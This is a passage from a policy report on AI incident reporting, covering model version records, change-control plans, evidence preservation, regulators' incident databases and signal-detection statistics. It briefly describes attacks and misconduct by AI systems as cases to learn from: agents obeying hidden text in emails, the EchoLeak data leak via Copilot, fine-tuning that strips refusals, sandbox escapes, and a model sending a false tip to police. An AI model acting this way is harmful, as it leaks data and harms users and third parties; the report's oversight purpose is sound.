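EU guidance is more specific about software, which the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) covers in a separate document. MDCG (2018) requires a new device identifier for a new version number, a change to critical warnings, or any change that affects the software's original performance, its safety or the interpretation of its data. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2018-5* gives new or modified algorithms and database structures as examples of larger changes, whereas a minor revision changes only the production identifier. American production identifiers have no equivalent entry for software, according to a comparison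 by the standards body BSI.

An AI developer could use both levels. New weights would get a new device identifier, and a corrected spelling mistake in the instructions would change only the production identifier. But it is hard to tell in advance which changes are minor. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports OpenAI's explanation that several changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial but may have caused the flattery in combination. If OpenAI had classified each change separately, it might have called them all minor. A safer rule for AI would be to treat every change to a model's behaviour as major unless the developer has tested the complete new version and found that the results stay within stated limits.

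### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

For many devices, the FDA requires a new review before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its software every few months would spend much of its time waiting for these reviews. In 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans, which set out future changes.

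FDA guidance divides a change plan into a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new hospitals. The plan could allow the maker to release each new version only if that version finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. If a hospital later reports a missed tumour, an investigator can check whether the version involved passed that test and whether the maker stayed within its plan.

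The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a much weaker equivalent. Signatories explain to the AI Office in a Model Report why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They also describe in broad terms how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. The AI Office doesn't approve those changes in advance.

A full change control plan would be hard to write for a general-purpose model, because no single test covers everything the model might do. A plan for one component is more realistic. For instance, a developer could commit to testing every new version of a filter on the same thousand malicious requests before release. That would give an investigator a baseline for the filter, though it wouldn't cover attacks that nobody had thought of when the developer chose the requests.

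### Software versions in crash reports and recalls

NHTSA's form for reporting crashes of automated vehicles has separate fields for the versions of the automation system, its hardware and its software. If a company claims that the version is confidential, NHTSA still receives it, but the public copy of the report omits it. This protects trade secrets but prevents outside researchers from comparing versions.

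Carmakers also carry out some recalls by sending new software to cars over the internet. In December 2023 Tesla used this method to recall about two million cars in the United States, after NHTSA found that the cars' Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Each car has its own identification number, so Tesla can record which cars have installed an update.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the new software had crashed. NHTSA needed to know when each car received the update to separate those crashes from earlier ones. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Two cars with the same software version could therefore behave differently. The same is true of an AI agent if customers can switch off its safeguards, so a version record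 has to include the settings as well as the version number.

### What AI rules ask for

Under the Code of Practice, one model can have many versions. The European Commission's text of the Safety and Security chapter gives examples of versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and defines "model" as the relevant version or versions. Signatories should therefore identify the version when they report "the model involved in the serious incident", as Measure 9.2 requires. But readers have to look up the definition to learn this, and an employee in a hurry might write only the product's name.

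Measure 9.2 also requires a root cause analysis that covers the inputs, the model's outputs and any failure or circumvention of its safeguards. A company can hardly write this analysis without knowing which safeguards were active, so the final report should contain more information about the version than the first. By then, officials may have spent weeks comparing the incident with the wrong cases.

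Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report when something has materially undermined the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, a change in how customers use the model, and serious incidents or near misses involving it or a similar model. If the signatory's own deliberate change to a model triggers the update, it must finish updating the report before it releases the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools haven't changed.

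The AI Office therefore learns about large changes but may not hear about small ones. Each updated Model Report has a changelog, a version number and a date, but the version number is for the document, not the model. A developer could release thirty versions of a model while the Model Report remains at version 4. An investigator couldn't then tell from the report which of the thirty was running on the day of an incident.

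In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents that involve GPAI models with systemic risk. Its fields follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm act legal would have expected a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without such a field, an official who receives two descriptions of the same intrusion has to work out whether the second replaces the first.

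The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is more detailed. It has separate fields for the model, serial number, software version and firmware version, and boxes for the type of report. Some fields, such as lot or batch number, suit physical products better than AI. The form has no separate field for the general-purpose model inside a system, its safeguards or its tools. A recruitment company could therefore fill in every field about its software without identifying the general-purpose model it used to reject applicants.

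State reports contain much less. California asks for the date of a critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, a short description in plain language and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. It does not ask for the model's version, even though the same law requires large developers to publish a report when they release a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model.

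### How a product name can hide a rise in incidents

Suppose a developer runs two versions of an agent under one name. It released version B recently, and most customers still use version A.

| Version | Incidents | Sessions | Incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 40 million | 0.2 |
| B | 3 | 5 million | 0.6 |
| Both | 11 | 45 million | 0.24 |

Incidents are three times as frequent with version B as with version A. A regulator that knows only the product's name would calculate a combined rate of 0.24 incidents per million sessions, slightly above version A's 0.2, and might see no reason to act. A regulator that knows the versions but not the number of sessions could wrongly conclude that version A is worse, because it had eight incidents and version B had three.

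Even a few incomplete reports can hide a difference between two versions' incident rates. If two of the three reports about version B omit the version, its known rate falls to one incident in 5 million sessions, or 0.2 per million, the same as version A's.

Eleven incidents are too few to prove that version B is worse. If both versions had the same underlying rate and the incidents were independent, each incident would have a 5 in 45 chance of involving version B, and the probability that three or more of the eleven did would be about 11%. If version B continued at its current rate and reached 12 incidents in 20 million sessions, while version A's figures stayed the same, the probability of version B accounting for 12 or more of the 20 incidents would be about 1.3%. A regulator that receives version numbers from the start could ask questions after version B's third incident, but without them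 it may not notice the rise until most customers have switched to version B.

The comparison also assumes that customers use the two versions for similar work. If security firms adopt version B first and use it to test networks, version B may cause more intrusions simply because it has more opportunities. In that case, the developer should compare sessions with similar tasks and tools.

Version numbers can also be too detailed. If every combination of weights, instructions, safeguards and tools has its own number, version B's 5 million sessions might be spread over a thousand combinations, averaging 5,000 sessions each, which is too few to give a useful rate. Recording each component in a separate field is better because analysts can first compare all sessions with the same weights and then all sessions with the same filter.

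*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies changed their practices in response. Incident counts are hard to compare without the number of test sessions. If a company had ten incidents before a change and five afterwards, the change may have worked, or the company may have run half as many test sessions.

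### What an investigator needs

A version number only identifies the product to examine. To find the cause of an incident, an investigator also needs evidence of what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts that evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of each part of an agent, including the instructions, the user's request, web pages or emails the agent read, the model's written reasoning and the actions it took. The paper recommends separate logs for the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools. If a bank's agent obeys hidden text in an email, the logs may show that the filter never examined the email, or that the filter flagged it and the agent received it anyway, and these two faults need different repairs.

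System documentation explains how the agent was built and what has changed. The paper recommends that reports give the exact model and system version, plus settings such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Developers should also log changes to training data, training methods and scaffolding for every new version. In a serious case, an investigator may need to run the same model version in the same environment, at the developer's offices or through a special connection.

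Information about tools includes each tool's name and version, the actions it allows and how the agent got access to it. The paper also recommends that developers record the tool's state before, during and after the incident. If an agent buys the wrong goods from a website, for example, the shop may later change the page, so only a record from the time of the purchase can show whether the agent misread the page or clicked a misleading button.

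A small change to a model's system instructions can matter as much as new weights. In May 2025, someone altered the system instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok, and it began to bring up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A record of the weights alone would not have shown this change.

Much of this information is too sensitive for a report that many officials will read. Logs can contain private conversations, and filter settings can help attackers. The paper therefore recommends including redacted logs in the report and providing complete ones on request. Public databases rarely contain this information because they depend on news stories and voluntary submissions.

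### A minimum version record

A workable compromise is to include a short version record in every report and store the sensitive material separately. Existing rules and research support most of the record's fields.

| Field | What the company would enter | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact version and a digital fingerprint of the file | *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* asks for the exact model version |
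| Scaffolding | Version of the surrounding software | The European Commission's high-risk form has a software version field |
| Instructions | A reference to a stored copy of the text | *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* includes system instructions in the logs |
| Safeguards | Filter versions and settings, including any switched off | The European Commission's Code treats different safeguards as different versions |
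| Tools | Names, versions, permitted actions and means of access | *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* asks for all four |
| Settings | Temperature and similar values | *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* asks for them so that investigators can recreate the incident |
| Dates of use | When the combination started and stopped running | *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends timestamps and change logs |
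| Release status | On sale, in testing or in internal use | California asks about internal use |
| Sessions | How often the version had run | None of the AI rules above asks for this, but a rate requires it |

A hash, or digital fingerprint, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights changes the hash, so two companies can compare hashes to check whether they have the same model without sharing the file.

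The bank, its software supplier and the developer each control different parts of the combination, so it may be impossible for any one of them to fill in the whole record. A developer could partly solve this by sending a version code with every answer, which the bank would store with its own logs. After an incident, the bank could quote the code even if it didn't know what had changed inside the model. If requests were routed among several models, the code would also show which one had answered.

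The record shouldn't delay the first notice. Software can generate most of it, but a company in the middle of an attack could send only the version code and add the other fields within a few days. A developer that can't produce the code probably can't tell which customers need a fix either.

### When a fix destroys the evidence

Stopping an attack can mean changing the software that an investigator needs to examine. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system that has reported a serious incident must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But it must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

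The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this broadly to cover any change that could harm the assessment, such as software updates, configuration changes to components involved in the incident, disabled monitoring tools and modified logs. Tightening a filter that failed would probably count. The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission, so a short message could be enough before an urgent repair.

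The rule on alterations refers to investigations that follow a report, which the provider may have up to 15 days to submit. A provider could therefore argue that the rule did not apply to a fix it installed an hour after the incident, two weeks before its report. An authority could reply that this reading defeats the rule's purpose, but the law would be clearer if it protected evidence from the moment the provider becomes aware of the incident.

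The rule also doesn't apply to the reports that providers of general-purpose models send under Article 55. It may take time to have much effect even for high-risk systems, because the amended Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

Software has an advantage over an infusion pump here, since engineers can copy it before they repair it. If an agent is sending files to an attacker, a sensible order would be:

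1. disconnect the agent from the outside address;
2. save the logs, instructions, filter settings and state of the tools;
3. tell the authority what will change;
4. install the fix and record the new version.

Disconnecting the agent might count as a configuration change under the draft guidance. A practical rule should allow it, because waiting to notify the authority first would let the attack continue. The saved copy will also be incomplete, because the developer can save its own filter but not a supplier's server or a web page that the attacker has since deleted.

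Routine deletion may threaten evidence more than hurried repairs do. When *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip that its model sent to Philadelphia police. If a customer's agent had sent the tip and Anthropic had kept the logs for only 30 days, the logs would have been deleted six weeks before the discovery.

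The Code of Practice warns that information about an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company becomes aware of it. Signatories must keep what they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, but this doesn't help if they have already deleted the logs. They must also keep descriptions of a model and its safeguards for at least ten years after its release. An investigator couldn't run a retired model from a description, so developers should also keep the weights of every version they have released.

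Keeping every conversation for years would create a large store of private information that thieves could target. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping conversations longer only where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent makes purchases or financial decisions. Version records contain little personal data, so developers could keep them much longer than conversations.

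### When a fault returns after a partial fix

Suppose a developer adds a filter on 3 March after an attacker used hidden text to take control of a customer's agent. On 10 March the same trick works against another customer. The Code of Practice doesn't clearly settle whether the second attack is a new incident. Signatories may include similar serious incidents in the first incident's report if they occur "within the reporting timelines". That phrase could mean the five days before the first report is due or the whole period until the final report.

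The question matters more because an incident can count as resolved under the Code even if the fault remains. A company could treat the case as resolved on 3 March, and the attack a week later would then look unrelated.

The developer can use the version record to decide whether the second attack needs a new report. If the second customer's agent didn't yet have the filter, the attack is little evidence of whether the filter works, and the developer can add the attack to the existing case. If the agent had the filter, the fix has failed at least once, and the developer should send a new report with its own deadline and the first report's case number. NHTSA's investigation of the Tesla recall depended on the same distinction between crashes before and after the update.

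The main objection is that fixes for AI models often reduce a fault without eliminating it, so some failures are predictable. A developer that honestly described its filter as 99% effective could have to file a new report for every attack that got past it. To avoid this, the developer could state its expected failure rate in closing the case. It would then list minor recurrences in a periodic summary and file a new report if the rate exceeded its estimate or an attacker reached another organisation's data.

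Outsiders rarely have enough information to judge whether a fix has worked. In 2025 researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A malicious email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that the public notices didn't explain how the defences had failed. To measure the remaining risk, an investigator would need detailed logs, as well as the change logs for the defences and the patch.

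### Models that other companies have changed

A software firm may fine-tune a developer's model on its own examples and sell the result under a new name. If the modified model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computer systems, the cause could be the original model, the firm's training or both, so the incident report needs to identify both versions.

Under the European Union's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), a component that is itself a device and is available separately gets its own unique device identifier (UDI), unless it is part of a configurable device that already has one. Systems that combine several devices also get their own UDI. Similarly, a modified AI model could get a new identifier and keep a record of the original's. If three firms reported similar attacks on differently named products, an official could then see whether all three had started with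 the same weights.

Testing both versions can often show whether a fault came from the original model or from the firm's later training. Suppose investigators send the same malicious request 200 times to each version, with identical tools and settings. If the original model complies twice and the modified one 90 times, the firm's training has probably removed a safeguard. If the original complies 80 times, the weakness largely predates the firm's training, and the developer's other customers need a warning.

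It is less clear who has to report when another company has modified the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that the company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original's training. Making a model stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of that. The company may therefore have no duty under Article 55, and the original developer could argue that a version it has never seen isn't its model.

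The Code of Practice partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to tell companies that modify their models about reporting channels. Reporting still depends on the modifying company's goodwill, and the company may not want to admit that its training caused the problem. Developers could make reporting a condition of the licence and require the company to keep its training data and change logs. This would work best for hosted models, because the developer can cut off a customer that doesn't comply.

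### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that has published a model's weights may know how many times people downloaded the file but not who has it now. It may therefore be unable to contact them the way a carmaker can write to registered owners about a recall. Some people who downloaded the file will have changed it, renamed it and published it again.

An investigator who finds a model on a criminal's computer can use a digital fingerprint to match it to a published version, but only if the file is unchanged. Even compressing the weights to fit a smaller computer produces a new fingerprint, although the model may behave almost exactly as before. Investigators then have to compare the two models' structure, weights or answers to unusual questions, which gives a probable match at best.

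A report on a changed model that a criminal runs on their own computer will often have blank fields. Only the criminal may know the instructions, tools or number of sessions, in which case nobody else can calculate an incident rate. The form should let the company enter "unknown" and explain how it identified the model, because an empty version field could mean that nobody checked or that nobody could find out.

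Developers can still reduce the harm by removing the faulty version from their own pages, publishing a corrected one and asking sites such as Hugging Face to put a warning on copies. Many people who upload modified models there name the original, so the site can also warn users of those versions. These steps help companies that want to update, but they won't stop a criminal from keeping the old version because it lacks a safeguard.

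A developer's duty to monitor a model may end when it withdraws the model, because the Code of Practice defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the developer retires the model from the market. This makes sense for a hosted model, which nobody can use once the developer switches it off. But downloaded copies keep running, and the developer may be the only organisation that could recognise its old model in a new attack. For models with published weights, the monitoring period should depend on whether people still use the model, which the developer can partly check from public download figures and incident databases.

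## Incident databases held by regulators

Regulators turn incident reports into database records so that staff can search, count and compare thousands of them without reading each one. The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 a report, excluding the cost of the staff who study them. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that a government could start with a small system for AI and expand it over time. Making the records accurate enough to use is harder than storing them.

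### From report to record

If a bank's AI agent breaks into a supplier's server, the bank, the supplier and the model's developer may each send a report. Intake software checks each report for missing fields and gives it a number. A person then has to code the report by choosing standard terms for what happened, so that a search finds every similar event whatever words the reporter used.

Medical device regulators in several countries share a list of device problems with 27 top-level categories, one of which covers software. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this list to compare American reports with European safety notices on 903 devices. Two investigators coded the notices independently and scored 0.80 for agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

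A list can also lack the right term. openFDA (2026), the FDA's public data service, shows 9,388 device reports from May to September 2026 under "Computer Software Problem", but 14,605 under a code for events that fit no available term. CISA's incident form similarly lacks a fitting term for AI agents that misuse passwords. Adding a code helps with new reports but makes them harder to compare with old ones. Sidhu and colleagues warn that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI technologies from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

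Staff also have to find duplicates. In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) removed them from the FDA's drug-reaction database, which cut it from 26.3 million reports to 20.3 million. Their program compares fields such as the drug, the reaction, the date and the patient's age and sex, and in some fields it allows one missing entry or one mistyped character. A looser rule would catch more duplicates but also delete genuine cases. The problem can be worse with devices. *Adverse events associated with basivertebral nerve radiofrequency ablation* began with 201 reports about a treatment for back pain and ended with 96.

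The three reports in the bank case would be difficult to match because they have little in common. The bank knows the product's name, the supplier knows which network address the intruder used, and the developer knows the model version. A shared case number would let staff link the reports immediately. A matching program might also wrongly merge a thousand separate incidents into one if a faulty update affects a thousand customers in the same way on the same day.

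Databases also need to link follow-up reports to the initial report. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) lists 31.2 million reports about 17.9 million cases in EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug reactions. There are more reports than cases because one case can have an initial report and several follow-ups. The agency also publishes a monthly list of cancelled reports so that companies and national authorities can correct their own copies.

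### Who files and who can read

| Database | Who files | Who can read it | What the public can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports (MAUDE) | Manufacturers, importers and some health facilities must; clinicians and patients may | Anyone | Patients' identities and trade secrets |
| Eudamed, for EU devices | Manufacturers, once its incident module is compulsory | Authorities in full; the public in part | Much of the incident data, though safety notices to users are public |
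| EudraVigilance, for EU medicines | Drug companies and national authorities | Regulators in full; companies and researchers in part; the public in aggregated form | Full case reports |
| US automated-vehicle crashes | Manufacturers and operators | Anyone | Personal data, and the software version and description of the crash if the company claims they are confidential |
| SaferProducts.gov, for US consumer goods | Consumers, health workers and public agencies | Anyone | The reporter's name and contact details |
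| EU Safety Gate, for consumer goods | National authorities | Anyone | The accident reports that companies send to authorities |

Before publishing a consumer's report on SaferProducts.gov, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission sends it to the manufacturer, which can comment or object that it is inaccurate. The agency normally publishes the report ten working days later. The law generally forbids the agency to publish a manufacturer's own reports about defects unless the manufacturer agrees or the agency has taken formal action.

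Europe's device records are still scattered. Four of Eudamed's six modules became compulsory in May 2026, but the incident-reporting module did not, so manufacturers still report to national authorities. Ren and colleagues had to collect safety notices from regulators' websites in 18 countries. They found 909 notices that matched their devices, of which 686 were relevant and 179 were unique. Of the 77 devices in the American reports or the European notices, 16 appeared in both, so a regulator that relied on one source would have missed many of the problems.

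The United States is moving in the other direction. In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which will hold reports on everything the agency regulates. The FDA planned to add device reports by the end of May, and the industry guide MedDeviceGuide lists MAUDE among the databases AEMS has replaced. In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects users of device data to gain charts, sorting tools and reports going back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covered about a decade. AEMS publishes reports in nearly real time, while the FDA updated its old drug database quarterly. Outsiders can spot patterns sooner, but staff have less time to remove duplicates and errors before publication.

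### What summary reports can hide

A public incident database is of little use if the important reports are kept elsewhere. For years the FDA let makers of about 100 kinds of medical device report injuries and malfunctions in summaries that only the agency could read, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. An FDA official said the programme was for well-known problems. More than a million reports accumulated over about 15 years, and KFF Health News found that companies filed over 480,000 in 2017 alone.

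The FDA ended that programme in 2019 but allowed other summaries to continue through exemptions it never announced. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of these summaries in *The BMJ*. In 57% of them, the manufacturer had chosen a code for events with no identified device or use problem. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which alone left almost 12,000 events uncounted.

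This is a warning for AI regulators, who may want summaries of minor incidents, such as sandbox escapes, to keep the number of reports manageable. A summary can save work without losing information if it has one coded row for each event, with its own date and outcome. The regulator should also publish the names of companies that are allowed to file summaries, so that researchers don't mistake a switch to summaries for a fall in incidents.

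### How a signal is found

A signal is information that suggests a product may be causing a harm and that somebody should investigate. To find signals, drug safety analysts look for a reaction that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that the expected share comes from reports on all the other drugs.

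The same method could work for model versions. Suppose a regulator has 660 reports about AI agents:

| | Intrusions | Other incidents | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model version | a = 12 | b = 48 | 60 |
| All other versions | c = 30 | d = 570 | 600 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of intrusions in the two rows:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (12/60) / (30/600) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4.

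Intrusions make up 20% of the reports about this version and 5% of the reports about the others.

With only 12 intrusions, some of the difference could be luck. The usual 95% confidence interval is

exp(ln PRR ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a+b) + 1/c − 1/(c+d))),

which runs from about 2.2 to 7.4. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a signal when the lower end is above 1 and there are at least five reports, so this version would qualify. Other analysts accept fewer reports. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of cancer drugs, requires three.

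Duplicates alone can create a signal. If 7 of the 12 intrusion reports describe the same break-in, the version has only 6 intrusions among 54 incidents. The PRR falls to 2.2 and the lower end of the interval to 0.97, so the signal disappears.

The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of formula. According to EMA's guideline, a low threshold produces more false alarms than staff can investigate, while a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real reactions. Even in an established system, few potential signals lead to a full assessment. In 2025, EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals, and its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 validated by EMA and the rest by national authorities.

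### Why the ratio doesn't measure risk

A PRR of 4 doesn't mean that the version is four times as likely to break into a computer. The formula contains only reports, so it says nothing about how often people used each version. Adding invented usage figures to the example can reverse the conclusion:

| | Intrusion reports | Sessions | Intrusion reports per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model version | 12 | 30 million | 0.4 |
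| All other versions | 30 | 60 million | 0.5 |

The version with the high PRR now has the lower rate of reported intrusions. Its PRR is high because its users report few other problems. If the developer cut those other problems from 48 to 24 and changed nothing else, the PRR would rise from 4 to 6.7, even though the product had become safer.

The ratio can also miss a serious danger that all versions share. If intrusions made up 20% of the reports about every version, each version's PRR would be 1 and no signal would appear. This could happen with AI models, since the same trick often works on models from several developers.

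*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* treats disproportionality ratios as a way to generate hypotheses, not to estimate risk or prove a cause. Raw counts can be even more misleading. A veterinary commentary, *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, compares two human painkillers. In 2024, paracetamol had 727 reports of adverse reactions and meloxicam had 10, probably because far more people take paracetamol.

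The usual methods also assume that a drug's effects stay the same, whereas an AI model can become more dangerous overnight after an update. Analysts can watch for a sudden rise in reports, but according to EMA's guideline, publicity, new users and duplicates also cause rises. News of the Hugging Face breach, for example, might have prompted companies to report older intrusions that they had ignored. General publicity about a product affects the PRR less, so analysts can track that instead. But the PRR changes slowly once a database holds many old reports, so an AI regulator should calculate it separately for the weeks after each major update.

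### FDA reports on devices that use AI

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well MAUDE, the FDA's existing database of medical device reports, works for AI. It linked 823 AI-enabled devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 MAUDE reports from the same period.

A few products account for most of the reports. A system that identifies microbes accounts for 319 of them and a blood glucose monitor for 275. Babic and colleagues report that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their breakdown by product type, the four most-reported types account for 776, or 82%. These products aren't necessarily the worst, because their makers may sell more of them or report more diligently.

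Many records lack basic facts, and the gaps are larger than for medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The study's counts of blank and uninformative entries give about 65% rather than 73%, which is still well above the general figure. Some gaps may be unavoidable. In one report, for example, the glucose monitor's maker wrote that the user had refused to help find the fault.

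The codes can also lead readers to worry about the wrong product. Only two of the 943 reports concern a death, and nothing in either narrative gives reason to blame the device. One patient's family said the death was unrelated. In another report, the manufacturer recorded an injury after a heart scan wrongly came back clear, but later traced the error to a human analyst. Codes can also understate harm. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers often record deaths as injuries or malfunctions, and two reports coded as malfunctions describe a heart monitoring system that failed to send emergency alerts.

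Some faults can't appear in a report about one patient. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient is healthy, the program may still be right, because it also gave a 20% chance of that result. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its estimates are clearly too high. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report quarterly on significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device.

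The same limit applies to AI agents, so a regulator needs counts from developers' logs as well as reports of individual incidents.

### Events that nobody reports

Every database leaves out incidents that nobody reported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combines surveys of health workers about medical devices and finds that, on average, 45% had encountered an adverse event but only 17% had ever reported one. These averages come from different sets of surveys with widely varying results, so comparing them doesn't give an exact reporting rate, but they suggest that many events go unreported.

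Who reports also affects what a database contains. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of MAUDE reports, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. Panajotovikj and Mestres, who excluded COVID-19 vaccines from their count, found that consumers send 53.4% of the reports in the FDA's drug database, while doctors send 70.5% of those in Japan's. Consumers may describe effects that a company would have dismissed, and doctors are more likely to name the condition correctly.

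An AI incident database that accepted reports only from developers would resemble MAUDE, where the company under scrutiny writes nearly every record. The AI database would miss intrusions that developers don't notice. Reports from victims would capture some of these, although many victims can't tell that an AI agent was involved.

### Records of AI incidents

No government yet runs a public database of incident reports from AI developers. In the EU, developers report incidents involving general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to the AI Office. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports, and the Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports, even in summary.

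California's Office of Emergency Services accepts incident reports from frontier developers and the public. The developers' reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Starting in January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

New York follows nearly the same plan. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires one reporting mechanism for developers and the public. The state must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Reports are exempt from the public-records law, even after the state passes them to another agency. The first annual summary is due to the governor and legislative leaders in 2028. New York opened an online portal for developers on 10 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)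 notes that the portal requires a login.

These records will be difficult to analyse. New York asks for the same few facts as California, which don't include the model version or a standard code for the type of incident. Its staff would have to code the descriptions before they could calculate a proportional reporting ratio (PRR). A developer that learns more "may", but need not, file an amended report, so a mistaken first account could stay on file. American medical device makers must report what they learn after their first report.

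Anonymous totals may also reveal too much or too little. Few companies train frontier models, and the reporting threshold is very high. If New York received two reports in a year and one concerned a breach that had been in the news, most readers could guess the company. If the state removed enough detail to prevent this, the summary might give little more than the number of reports.

### Collections built from news stories

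Public information about AI incidents comes mainly from collections that rely on the news. The OECD's monitor searches reputable media for reports of harm. Volunteers and editors maintain the AI Incident Database, and another collection, AIAAIC, also accepts public submissions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database offers several coding schemes because reasonable people may classify the same event differently, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

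The news covers incidents that happen in public, such as robotaxi crashes, far better than those a company can keep quiet, such as intrusions. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to Philadelphia police would probably never have reached a news-based collection if the company hadn't disclosed it.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, ask whether such collections can still show if a risk is growing. A rise in the number of incidents can mean that a technology has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested. Health officials have similar problems with incomplete counts of disease, so they often describe an epidemic's phase instead of giving an exact rate. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

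1. no known cases;
2. rare cases;
3. rapid growth, with incidents rising faster than use;
4. a steady high level without effective countermeasures;
5. a steady but lower level, with countermeasures that work;
6. rare and mild cases under effective control.

Abraham and colleagues tested the idea on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report collisions and the distance their cars drive. The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, based on 565 news reports. It had none in 57% of the months, and incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in it. A statistical model corrected for delays and distance driven, but it could not reliably identify the phases from the news data. The researchers conclude that a panel of experts should decide, with the model's output as one piece of evidence.

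Intrusions by AI agents would be harder to assess than car crashes because no public figure measures how much agents are used, as miles driven does for cars. For deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub. Bookmarks are a weak substitute for a count of sessions because they don't show whether anyone used the software or for what.

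Expert panels have weaknesses too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that analysts might draw the boundaries between phases differently. But people will draw conclusions from the data whether or not a panel does. Four days after the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model", *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

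### Publication or secrecy for cyber incidents

Publishing incident reports lets outsiders check both companies and regulators. Everhart and colleagues could measure late reporting by device makers, and Babic and colleagues could show how poor MAUDE's records on AI were, only because the database is public. Nobody outside government could repeat either study with California's or New York's reports. Publication also helps customers. For example, a bank choosing between two agents would want to know that one had repeatedly entered other companies' systems.

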